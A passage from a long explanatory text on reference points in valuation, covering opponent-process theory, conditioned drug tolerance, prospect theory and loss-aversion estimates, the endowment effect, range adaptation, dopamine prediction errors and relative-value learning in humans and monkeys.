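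Attempts to find the opponent process in the body have also given mixed results. Solomon suggested that for painful stimuli it might consist of endorphins, the brain's own opiate-like substances. If so, naloxone, a drug that blocks opiates, should make a familiar pain feel as bad as it did at first. Naloxone increased rats' reactions to heat and people's reactions to electric shock, but not the pain people reported in a standard cold test. Solomon replied that the theory predicts a large effect only in people already used to the pain, since only they have a strong opponent process to block. He proposed giving naloxone to experienced sauna bathers, who should find the heat unbearable again and feel no exhilaration afterwards. His reply is consistent with the theory, but it also means the negative results had not really tested it.

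The theory is also hard to refute because its scope is flexible. Solomon and Corbit allow that some feelings have no opponent process, and they suggest nausea and perhaps some aesthetic pleasures as examples. They offer no rule for predicting which ones, so an after-effect supports the theory, while a missing one need not count against it. Solomon was uneasy that no experiment had yet refuted it, and wrote, "Perhaps it overexplains." According to *How absent negativity relates to affect and motivation*, the theory has been immensely influential among researchers who study relief, but *The dynamic opponent relativity model* reports that neuropsychological models have largely left it out in recent decades.

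### Is the opposing response learned?

Solomon and Corbit held that the opponent process grows through repetition alone. The psychologist Shepard Siegel (not the Siegel of the exam study) proposed that much of the growth is learned. When a drug disturbs the body, the body counteracts the disturbance. If the same cues, such as a particular room or a needle, come before the drug each time, they begin to trigger the counteraction in advance, as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. Psychologists call this a *conditioned compensatory response*. It would explain *tolerance*, the shrinking effect of a repeated dose.

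Siegel's account predicts that tolerance will depend on where someone takes the drug. Researchers can measure how well morphine dulls a rat's pain by how the rat reacts to a hot plate. *Evidence from rats that morphine tolerance is a learned response* (1975) reports that rats became tolerant only when reliable cues preceded the drug. The cues could also make tolerant rats unusually sensitive to pain, which Solomon notes happened when the rats received an injection of salt water instead of morphine. Siegel's *Morphine tolerance acquisition as an associative process* (1977) adds that if tolerance is learned, repeatedly presenting the cues without the drug should remove it. In further experiments, this procedure abolished rats' established tolerance to morphine's effect on body temperature.

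Cues can affect whether a dose of heroin is fatal. *The heroin overdose mystery* (Siegel, 2016) describes a man in Budapest who died after injecting about as much heroin as he had taken safely the day before. He usually injected at home with his wife, but that day he injected in a public toilet to hide his drug use from her. Most of the overdoses that survivors in Newark and Barcelona described in interviews had also happened in unfamiliar settings, although such reports depend on memory. *Heroin "Overdose" Death* (Siegel, Hinson and colleagues, 1982) provides firmer evidence from experiments. Among rats with experience of heroin, those given the test dose in a new environment died twice as often as those given it in the usual one.

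Solomon objected that babies born to opiate-addicted mothers are highly tolerant to an opiate medicine, even though nothing around them resembles the womb. He also asked why cues should trigger the opposing response rather than the drug's own effect, since some users seem to get pleasure from the needle itself. Two of the earlier experiments also favour the view that the opposing response grows without learning. The ducklings that saw their object for six minutes without a break had no earlier separations to learn from, and Overmier's dogs grew used to shocks that came without a signal. The result with the dogs is less decisive, because the room itself could have served as a cue.

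The two accounts are partly compatible. Siegel accepts that the body counteracts even a first dose without learning, and Solomon and Corbit accept that cues can come to trigger an opponent process. The drug experiments show that learning can account for a substantial part of the opponent process's growth. But they measured pain sensitivity, body temperature and survival, so they provide little evidence about whether people also learn the after-effects of ordinary pleasures.

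### After-effects and fixed rewards

A reward function fixed over external outcomes contains no such after-effect, learned or unlearned. If a learner receives a reward of 10 for ten steps and 0 afterwards, the reward never drops below 0, however often this repeats. The learner's prediction error may be negative when the reward first stops, but this error disappears with repetition, as in the example of the three-year job. In Solomon and Corbit's theory, the after-effect grows with repetition.

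An opponent process could change what a learner seeks out. Suppose a parachute jump gives a reward of −10 for each step in the air and 0 on the ground. A fixed-reward learner with no other reason to jump would learn to avoid jumping, and a hundred jumps would not change that. To give it an experienced parachutist's taste for jumping, a designer would have to make its reward depend on an internal state that carries over from earlier jumps.

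## Loss aversion and choice relative to a reference point

Most of the evidence so far concerns how people feel after an event, but economists usually study reference points through choices, especially between gambles. Their best-known theory of this kind is *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In prospect theory, people judge a bet by how much they might gain or lose relative to a reference point, rather than by the total wealth they might end up with, as in the older theory of choice under risk.

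### The value function

The theory gives each gain or loss x a value v(x). Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, set out the formula with the 1992 estimates:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

A gain of 100 therefore has a value of 57.5 and a loss of 100 a value of −129.5. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), is the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain, here 2.25. This was the median for 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who chose between gambles without real money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman did not report how much the students differed. Researchers in finance were still using 2.25 in simulations almost thirty years later.

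The formula combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The first is that people code outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. The second is *diminishing sensitivity*, meaning each extra dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point. With an exponent of 0.88, a gain of $200 is worth only 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. The third is loss aversion, which the formula expresses as λ greater than 1.

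Coding outcomes as gains and losses relative to a reference point doesn't by itself affect choices. If v(x) equaled x, moving the reference point would change the value of every option by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

Diminishing sensitivity makes the reference point matter even without loss aversion. Suppose λ is 1 and the exponent is 0.88, and ignore the theory's claim that people misjudge probabilities. Someone can have $50 for certain or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. The sure amount has a value of 31.3 and the coin toss 28.8, so she takes the $50. Now suppose she receives $100 and, once she thinks of it as hers, must either give back $50 or toss a coin to lose all of it or none. The values are −31.3 and −28.8, so she gambles. Both times she is choosing between ending up with $50 and having an even chance of $100 or nothing, so her choice changes only because her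 reference point has changed. A higher λ would make no difference, because it would multiply both values in the second choice equally.

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) finds diminishing sensitivity on average across 812 estimates from 166 papers. But according to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), 24 percent of the estimates for losses and 14 percent of those for gains put the exponent at 1 or more, which means sensitivity does not diminish.

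Loss aversion also doesn't require the reference point to move. A designer could multiply every reward below zero by 2.25, and the learner would still have a fixed reward, because a loss of 10 would count as −22.5 whatever the learner had received before. Conversely, the simple model of hedonic adaptation has a moving reference point but no loss aversion. An agent with both would tend to lose more from a pay cut than it had gained from an equal raise.

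### Status quo or expectations

Prospect theory doesn't specify the reference point. Researchers usually assume it is the status quo, meaning what the person has now. This is reasonable for a coin toss in a laboratory, but often less so elsewhere. If a manager promises a worker a $5,000 raise and then gives her $2,000, she is better off than before, but she might well react as if she had lost $3,000.

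In 2006 the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people use their recent expectations as the reference point. In their theory, an outcome has its ordinary value plus a *gain–loss* value, which depends on how it compares with what the person expected. If she was uncertain, she compares the outcome with each one she thought possible, weighting each comparison by the probability she gave that possibility.

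For example, suppose someone expects an even chance of $100 or nothing, and for simplicity let the exponent be 1 and λ be 2. She compares the outcome she gets with both possible outcomes, weighted equally. If she wins, the gain–loss value is half of 100, or 50. If she gets nothing, it is half of −200, or −100. The average is −25, which reduces the value of the gamble from 50 to 25. She would therefore prefer a fully expected $30, which involves no gain or loss.

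Expectations also depend on plans. A shopper who sets out to buy a pair of shoes already expects to own them, so leaving without them is a loss. She may therefore accept a higher price than someone who came only to look. Kőszegi and Rabin account for this by requiring people's expectations to match what they will actually choose.

People mostly expect to keep what they have, so the two kinds of reference point are hard to tell apart. Experimenters can separate them by giving everyone a mug and varying the chance of being able to swap it for something else. Everyone then owns a mug, but some have more reason than others to expect to keep it. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster reported in 2011 that people with little chance of a swap were keener to keep the mug when they did get the choice, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts. Ori Heffetz and John List reported in 2014 that expectations made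 little difference in their experiments.

Brown and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis of brand choice by Neumann and Böckenholt, which covered 109 estimates of λ from 33 studies. Estimates were lower in studies that used an external reference point, such as the prices of other brands on the shelf, than in those that used an internal one, such as the price a shopper remembers. This suggests that what people remember matters, but a remembered price could be either an expectation or a record of what they used to pay.

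### The endowment effect

The best-known evidence for the status quo as a reference point is the *endowment effect*, in which people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Someone who would pay at most $3 for a mug might refuse to sell it for less than $6 a few minutes after receiving it as a gift. Loss aversion can explain the difference if λ is about 2, because getting the mug is a gain for a buyer, while giving it up is a loss for its owner and so weighs about twice as much.

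The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker favour a different explanation, which the economist Jason Collins summarizes in *The case against loss aversion*. They argue that people show *inertia*, a tendency to leave things as they are unless they have a good reason to change. Few people would bother to swap one ten-dollar bill for another, but not because they dread losing the first. Similarly, someone who has no clear preference between a mug and a pen will keep whichever she has.

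Inertia can also explain the difference in prices if people are unsure what a mug is worth to them. A person who thinks it is worth between $3 and $6 may be unwilling to buy it for more than $3 or to sell it for less than $6, even if she gives losses no extra weight.

If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, people who are more averse to losing money should also show a larger endowment effect. Mrkva and colleagues found this correlation in 2020. In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) suspected that it arose because both tasks used similar wording and encouraged people to look for the best bargain. When they changed the gambles to remove this problem, they found only a weak correlation, and people who showed no loss aversion for small sums still showed an endowment effect.

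Their experiments also showed a small sign of inertia. They asked some people to "accept" or "reject" a bet, and others to choose between the same bet and getting zero. The outcomes were identical, but people were somewhat more cautious when they could reject the bet and leave things as they were. The average λ was 1.00 with the accept-or-reject wording and 0.84 with the other. The endowment effect is therefore good evidence that people's choices depend on what they already have, but weak evidence that they weigh losses more heavily than gains.

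### How large is loss aversion?

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that most people find 50–50 bets with equal gains and losses "distinctly unattractive". Collins explains in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption* that the 1979 paper didn't report an experiment to support this. Yechiam (2018) argues that researchers over-interpreted much of the early evidence. Researchers have since published hundreds of estimates of λ, and three analyses of them give very different results.

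In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, the largest such analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) calculated a mean loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955 from 607 estimates in 150 articles, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. They included laboratory experiments and data from stock prices, television game shows and surveys about transport. They left out studies that compared buying and selling prices, since most of these had not set out to estimate λ, so their result doesn't depend on the endowment effect.

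In the 2021 working paper, about 94 percent of the estimates were above 1. The median was 1.69, lower than the raw mean of 1.97 because some estimates were very large. Zeif and Yechiam point out that a plain average of λ can also be misleading. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains and another does the opposite, their λs are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two biases cancel out.

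The estimates also don't all measure quite the same thing. Some studies use one exponent for gains and another for losses, which makes λ depend on the unit of money. For example, with an exponent of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a person whose λ is 2 when researchers count in dollars has a λ of 1.26 when they count in cents, even though the person's choices are the same. Using a single exponent for both gains and losses avoids the problem.

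Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, fitted the same model to data from published experiments with gambles that mixed gains and losses. They included only experiments for which they could get the original data, which gave them 19 estimates from 17 articles. The average λ was 1.31. According to Zeif and Yechiam, only six of the 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion on their own. This method makes the estimates easier to compare, but it leaves out most of the evidence.

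In 2025 Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data. For gambles with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order, they found a λ of 1.07, which was not significantly different from 1. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), a study of loss aversion and other biases in language models, reports this figure.

A coin toss in which a person loses $100 on tails illustrates how much these differences matter. If the person weights the two probabilities equally, the smallest gain G on heads that makes the bet acceptable satisfies G^0.88 = λ × 100^0.88, so G = 100 × λ^(1/0.88).

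| Estimate | λ | Smallest acceptable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students | 2.25 | $251 |
| Brown and colleagues, all 607 estimates | 1.955 | $214 |
| Walasek and colleagues, 19 reanalysed datasets | 1.31 | $136 |
| Yechiam and Zeif, equal-sized and unordered gambles | 1.07 | $108 |

The studies used different exponents, and the table applies 0.88 to all of them only to make them comparable. With an exponent of 1, the gains would be $225, $196, $131 and $107. With either exponent, a person with the highest λ would reject a gamble between winning $200 and losing $100, while a person with the lowest λ would accept one between winning $110 and losing $100.

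### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers present the gambles. Many researchers use a list in which the gain stays the same and the loss increases. In one list, people consider investments with an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Researchers estimate λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss a person rejects. Someone who rejects everything has a λ of at least 10, while someone who rejects only losses of $50 or more has a λ of at least 2. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that people who answered at random would have an average λ of well over 3, because most of the losses are much smaller than the gain.

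An ordered list could also encourage people to look for the best item, as they would in a multiple-choice test. Zeif and Yechiam tested this with 400 people online, who considered coin tosses that paid $6 or lost between $2 and $7. The average λ was 1.59 when the losses increased from one question to the next and 1.32 when the same questions came in random order.

They then made the list symmetric, with a gain of $6 and losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8 in random order. Now 51 percent of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, compared with 23 percent in the earlier experiment. The average λ fell to 0.92, which is consistent with people giving gains and losses equal weight. Someone who does so might accept or reject the even bet. Their λ would be 0.86 (6 divided by 7) if they accepted it and 1 if they rejected it, and 0.92 is about halfway between these.

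These results cast doubt on estimates from lists of increasing losses, but a symmetric list is also biased. Random answers to it average close to λ = 1, so careless participants would hide some loss aversion. Carelessness can't fully explain the results, because people's answers still depended strongly on the size of the loss.

Loss aversion also depends on the amount of money. Across their studies with symmetric gambles, Zeif and Yechiam found very weak loss aversion for average losses of $40 (λ = 1.16) and stronger loss aversion for $100 (λ = 1.54), so 1.54 is probably a better guide than 1.07 for the bet in the table. They assumed an exponent of 1, which means a typical participant would have needed a gain of about $154 to offset a $100 loss. But these gambles were all hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

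Proponents of loss aversion can't simply give up the claim that it applies to small bets and defend it only for large ones. People may reject large bets because money is worth more to them when they have less of it, which doesn't involve a reference point. For small bets this effect is negligible. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if it were strong enough to make people reject small bets, they would also reject large bets on absurdly good terms. The predictions of prospect theory and the older expected utility theory should therefore differ most clearly for small bets.

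But $100 is still small in this sense. Economists often assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth. Under that assumption, a person with $50,000 would need a possible gain of about $100.20 to risk losing $100 on a coin toss. The decreasing value of money therefore can't explain why people in the experiment wanted around $154. Some loss aversion seems to remain at these stakes even with symmetric gambles, though it is much weaker than the traditional figure of 2.25 implies.

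### How the range of bets changes loss aversion

The estimates might also disagree because λ depends on the bets a person has recently seen. In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart reported that loss aversion could disappear or reverse when they changed the range of gains and losses on offer. They were testing *decision by sampling*, a theory in which people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts they have seen. Suppose the gains in an experiment are $10, $20, $30 and $40, and the losses are $5, $10, $15 and $20. A $20 gain is then the second-smallest gain, while a $20 loss is the largest loss. A person who judged amounts by rank would treat the loss as much bigger than the gain, even if they had no general aversion to losses.

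*No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, by Quentin André and Bart de Langhe, argues that the experiments don't support this conclusion. Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different gambles in each condition, so the change in λ might have come from the gambles instead of the people. When André and de Langhe used only the gambles common to all conditions, λ was the same in each.

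Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, accept this result but not the conclusion. People in different conditions accepted the gambles those conditions had in common at very different rates, which prospect theory with a constant λ doesn't predict. Walasek and colleagues conclude that λ is an unreliable measure of loss aversion. The range of gambles evidently affected people's choices in these experiments, but it is less clear that it changed how they weighed losses.

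A reanalysis of brain scans provides evidence that the change happens gradually. Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, used data from two groups of 54 people, who each accepted or rejected 256 coin-toss bets in a scanner. Possible losses were $5 to $20 for both groups. Possible gains were $5 to $20 for the *narrow* group and $10 to $40 for the *wide* group. Nobody learned the outcome of any bet until the end.

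| Measure | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| λ in the first 16 bets | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| λ in the last 16 bets | 1.07 | 1.51 |
| λ over all bets | 1.04 | 1.51 |
| Bets accepted, where expected values overlapped | 54% | 41% |

(Brochard and colleagues report the logarithm of λ. The table converts it back, assuming natural logarithms.)

Both groups began with about the same loss aversion. By the end, the narrow group had almost none and the wide group had more than at the start. The wide group also accepted fewer of the bets whose average payoffs both groups had seen, as if better offers elsewhere had made these look poor.

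This evidence for adaptation has two weaknesses. The gap between the groups was absent in the first 16 bets and clear in the last 16, but a direct test of whether it grew over time was not statistically significant. Also, two bets with the same average payoff can involve different gains and losses, so André and de Langhe's objection partly applies here.

Brochard and colleagues propose that the cause is a limit on how fast neurons can fire. If a neuron already fires at its maximum rate for a gain of $20, it can't fire faster for $40. To represent the whole range, it must respond less to each extra dollar, which is a form of range adaptation. Suppose that a neuron's response goes from 0 to 100 over whatever range a person has seen. In the narrow group, gains and losses both span $15, so each dollar changes the response by 6.7. In the wide group, losses still span $15 but gains span $30, so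 each dollar of gain changes the response by only 3.3. A loss would then weigh twice as much as an equal gain in the wide group and the same in the narrow group. The measured λs, 1.51 in the wide group and 1.04 in the narrow group, differ in this direction, as if the wide group had adapted part of the way.

Their own model is an artificial neural network. Some of its units respond to gains and others to losses, and both send signals to a second layer that combines them into the value of the bet. When units in the two layers are active together, the connection between them tends to weaken, which keeps the signals within the range the second layer can represent. The network adapts without feedback on whether any bet was won or lost, which matches the experiment, where people saw only offers.

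Brochard and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes that helps to evaluate options. In the lateral part of Brodmann area 11, activity distinguished between different gains less sharply in the wide group than in the narrow group, but distinguished between losses about equally well in both, as the model predicts. None of the other four parts showed the full pattern, and the researchers did not correct their statistics for testing several parts.

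People's choices supported the model better than the scans did. The researchers fitted the network to people in one group and used it to predict how they would have behaved with the other group's bets. A version that adapted made smaller errors than one that didn't. It also correctly predicted that the wide group would accept fewer of the bets with overlapping expected values, whereas the version without adaptation predicted that they would accept more. But the two versions matched the brain activity about equally well, so the scans don't show that the orbitofrontal cortex adapts in the way the model proposes.

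If λ depends on the range of bets, some published estimates may partly reflect the researchers' expectations. A researcher who expects λ to be about 2 has good reason to offer gains up to twice the size of the losses, because people will then find many of the bets hard to decide. Offering that range could itself push λ towards 2. Such dependence would also mean that people's values can adapt even when their reference point stays fixed. In the experiment with the two groups, zero separates gains from losses throughout, but the weight of a dollar gained changes with the other bets on offer.

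## Relative value in human and animal learning

People in the gambling experiments read the possible gains and losses off a screen, but in everyday life people and animals mostly learn what things are worth by trying them. Experiments on this kind of learning show that brains respond to the difference between actual and expected outcomes. They also show that people can misjudge an option's value because they judged it against the options they learned about alongside it.

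### Dopamine and prediction errors

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine, while monkeys received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons responded to the signal instead of the juice. If the signal came and the juice did not, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that the prediction error δ in reinforcement learning behaves the same way. Researchers have since found similar signals in the human midbrain.

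A learner can arrive at absolute values even though its prediction errors are relative, so these recordings don't show that brains store relative values. In an experiment that Philippe Tobler, Christopher Fiorillo and Schultz published in 2005, monkeys saw a picture that signalled one of two amounts of juice, with equal probability. A drop of 0.15 ml made the neurons fire more when the alternative was 0.05 ml and less when it was 0.5 ml, as expected if they signal prediction errors. But they responded about equally strongly to the larger amount in each pair, although the prediction error in millilitres was more than four times as large in some pairs as in others. The neurons had apparently adjusted to the spread of the possible rewards as well as to the average, an effect called range adaptation.

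### Momentary happiness

Over a few minutes, people's feelings also follow prediction errors. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, and the model that explained them best was:

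happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ fᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ fᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ fᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if the person took that instead, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's result minus its expected value. The forgetting factor f, between 0 and 1, makes recent trials count more. Rutledge and colleagues call it γ, but it is unrelated to the discount factor in a return. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, which uses the same model, interprets this constant as a happiness set point.

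The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ were all positive on average, and w₃ was larger than w₂. Suppose that w₂ is 4 and w₃ is 7 points per pound. A gamble with equal chances of winning £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1, so if someone takes it and gets nothing, her happiness changes by 4 − 7 = −3. If the gamble had been between losing £2 and losing nothing, getting nothing would have changed her happiness by −4 + 7 = 3. A higher expectation makes her happier while she waits, but lowers her happiness by a larger amount once she learns the result.

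On average, the equation explained 47 percent of the variation in a person's ratings. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a reward from five trials earlier had 8 percent of the effect of one just received. The participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but they ended the experiment no happier than they began. The same pattern held among 22 people who could see their running total throughout, and among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones without pay. In another version, the experimenters hid half of the results. Choosing a gamble with a good expected value made people happier even when they never saw how it turned out.

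The equation doesn't quite describe a hedonic treadmill, although Rutledge and colleagues connect their findings with one. If someone took a certain £1 on every trial, her happiness would rise to w₀ + 2.56 × w₁ and stay there, because the model doesn't subtract a certain reward that she has come to expect. Only the gambles have a reference point, set by the odds on the screen. The researchers suggest that in a changing environment people would keep updating what they expect, and so adapt to a lasting improvement, but their experiment didn't test this.

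The reference point also seems to depend on what a person needs to learn. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The players could see how many points they would get if each car won, and these amounts were random. They had to learn from experience which car won more often. They considered both the points and the chances when choosing, but their happiness mainly followed the *probability prediction error*, which is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus their estimated chance of winning. A person who thought her car had an 80 percent chance would have an error of 0.2 if it won, whether the win was worth 10 points or 80. Models based on this error explained happiness better than models that used the number of points. The size of a prize gave players no information about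 future rounds, which may be why it affected their happiness so little.

The evidence linking happiness to dopamine is weaker than the evidence linking it to prediction errors. Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, rose and fell with the same quantities as happiness. However, a statistical test didn't show that events affected people's happiness ratings through this activity. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes more direct evidence from a later experiment, in which prediction errors had a larger effect on people's happiness after they took a drug that raised their dopamine levels.

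### Choosing between options from different pairs

Researchers use a *transfer test* to find out whether people learn absolute or relative values. Participants first learn by trial and error which symbol is better in each of several fixed pairs. They then choose between symbols from different pairs, usually without seeing the results. Participants who have learned how much reward each symbol gives will choose the one that gives more, but those who have learned only which symbol was better in its own pair may choose the wrong one.

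In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) gave this test to 60 people. They used four pairs of symbols. In each pair, one symbol led to the better outcome 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent of the time.

| Pair | Possible outcomes | Average payoff, better symbol | Average payoff, worse symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
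| Large gain | Win €1 or nothing | 75 cents | 25 cents |
| Small gain | Win 10 cents or nothing | 7.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Small loss | Lose 10 cents or nothing | −2.5 cents | −7.5 cents |
| Large loss | Lose €1 or nothing | −25 cents | −75 cents |

In the transfer test, participants chose the better small-gain symbol 71 percent of the times it appeared and the worse large-gain symbol only 41 percent, although the large-gain symbol paid more than three times as much on average. Participants also preferred the small-gain symbol when they had to choose between the two. This is a relative value bias, a preference for an option that was the better one in its original context over one that pays more.

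An ordinary reinforcement learner wouldn't make this mistake. Its estimates for the two symbols would settle near 7.5 and 25 cents, and it would choose the second. To explain the bias, Bavard and colleagues changed the reward that the learner receives. Their relative reward is 1 for the better outcome that a pair offers and 0 for the worse, so winning 10 cents and escaping a €1 loss both count as 1. People's choices fitted a mixture of this and the plain amount of money:

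reward = ω × relative reward + (1 − ω) × absolute reward

The average ω was about 0.5. At that weight, with money in euros, winning 10 cents is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and winning €1 is worth 1. The better small-gain symbol then has a value of 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.41 and the worse large-gain symbol a value of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so the learner prefers the small-gain symbol even though it pays less on average. Any ω above about 0.26 produces this reversal.

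Other experiments have found the same bias. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed several of them. In one, by Gold and colleagues, 75 people learned about pairs of symbols. With some pairs they could win, and with others they could only lose or break even. When they later chose between the better symbol from a losing pair and the worse symbol from a winning pair, they chose correctly only 40 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Forty-seven of them had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, so the figure doesn't describe a typical group. But the bias also appeared in a set of experiments with 800 people. When they chose between a 25 percent chance of 10 points and a 75 percent chance of 1 point, they picked the 10-point option only 42 percent of the time, although it was worth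 over three times as much on average.

In Bavard and colleagues' experiments, people with a higher ω learned the 10-cent pairs better but did worse in the transfer test, so the bias doesn't result from poor learning. People also relied more on relative value when they could see what the rejected symbol would have paid, and when they had noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs. A model with absolute rewards predicted their choices better than one with relative rewards in the first half of a session, but worse in the second half.

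The reference point in these experiments differs from the one in hedonic adaptation. The four pairs appeared in a mixed order, so a person might see a €1 loss pair a few seconds after a 10-cent gain pair. A single reference point that drifted towards recent outcomes would be much the same for both pairs. People must have judged each outcome against the pair it belonged to, so they had to remember several contexts at once.

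### Range adaptation, local goals or repetition

Range adaptation is one explanation of the bias. It rescales each outcome r by the smallest and largest outcomes in its context:

rescaled outcome = (r − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Under range adaptation, for example, outcomes of 14, 50 and 86 points in the same context become 0, 0.5 and 1. A well-known alternative, *divisive normalization*, divides each outcome by the sum of all the outcomes in the context. An 86 is then worth 0.86 beside a 14, but only 0.57 if there is also a 50. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, tested this prediction in experiments with 500 people in total. Adding a third option didn't make the best option less attractive afterwards, and if anything made it more attractive, which counts against divisive normalization. Range adaptation fit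 better, but not perfectly, because people chose middle options almost as rarely as the worst ones.

Molinaro and Collins propose that people instead reward themselves for reaching a goal, which in these tasks is to pick the best option on the screen. The learner receives ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × outcome, where the goal signal is 1 if it chose the best available option and 0 otherwise. This would explain why middle options do so badly, since choosing one usually means missing the goal. Separate evidence indicates that people find success rewarding in itself. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, participants' happiness depended on both the money they received and how well they performed a skill task, even though performing well earned them no extra money.

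In many experiments the two explanations predict nearly the same choices, and for the four pairs of Bavard and colleagues, the goal model is mathematically identical to the mixture of relative and absolute reward. To separate them, Molinaro and Collins taught 50 people about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low, a middle and a high symbol, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. The middle symbol of the first set (M1) often appeared with only the low symbol, while the middle symbol of the second set (M2) often appeared with only the high one. As a result, M1 was the best option on half of its trials, and M2 never was. Range adaptation gives both middle symbols a value of 0.5 because both sets run from 14 to 86, whereas the goal model favours M1.

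People chose M1 over M2 76 percent of the time. They also estimated M1's value at about 56 points and M2's at about 39. Range adaptation could still explain this if people treated each pair as a separate context, with M1 at the top of its range and M2 at the bottom. Molinaro and Collins tried to rule this out by repeating the experiment with the missing symbol and its points still visible but not available to choose, and they got the same result. This makes the explanation less plausible, but people might still have ignored a symbol they couldn't choose.

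The experiment doesn't rule out a third explanation. People who chose well would have picked M1 many times during learning and M2 hardly ever, so they might have preferred M1 out of habit. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that repetition accounts for most of the bias in experiments like this one. In their model, people learn the absolute value of each option and, separately, become a little more inclined to choose an option each time they choose it.

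Wagner and colleagues tested this with two symbols that each paid out 70 percent of the time. One was paired with a symbol that paid out 50 percent of the time, and the other with a symbol that paid out 40 percent of the time. If people subtract the average of each pair, they should prefer the symbol with the weaker partner. In the transfer test, however, 71 percent of people preferred the one with the stronger partner. Participants had met that pair 50 times and the other pair only 30 times, so they had chosen its better symbol more often.

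| Explanation | M1 or M2? | The 70 percent symbol from the pair met 50 times, or 30 times? |
|---|---|---|
| Range adaptation over the whole set | No preference | No preference |
| Reward for reaching the goal | M1 | 30 times |
| Repetition | M1 | 50 times |
| What people chose | M1 (76%) | 50 times (71%) |

The repetition model also fitted best in most of the 15 data sets that Wagner and colleagues analysed, including those of Bavard and colleagues. In one of Wagner and colleagues' own tasks, however, a model of relative value fitted better. More practice with a pair could also make people more certain of how much reward its symbols give, and they might have preferred the symbol they were surer of.

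These explanations differ on how far human reward is relative. Range adaptation changes the reward itself, so the same 50 points count for more in one context than in another. A reward for reaching a goal also depends on context, although the person registers the actual outcome as well. If repetition is the cause, people's rewards and value estimates could be entirely absolute, and the bias would come only from how they choose. The transfer test is therefore clearer evidence that people's preferences depend on context than that their rewards do.

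### Monkeys and slow changes in reward

Experiments with people usually last under an hour. Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021), in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, followed three monkeys for months as they chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of blackcurrant juice. For weeks at a time, two monkeys could get only 0 to 0.5 ml per trial. In other periods, their range was 0.5 to 1 ml or the full 0 to 1 ml. The third monkey had a wide range and then a low one.

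The researchers used these choices to estimate each monkey's *utility function*, a curve showing how much each amount of juice is worth to the animal. They first found the guaranteed amount that a monkey liked as much as an even chance of the smallest and largest amounts, and gave it a utility halfway between theirs. They then repeated this within each half. The curves were typically S-shaped. At the bend in the middle, the monkey switched from seeking risk to avoiding it, as people in prospect theory do at their reference point.

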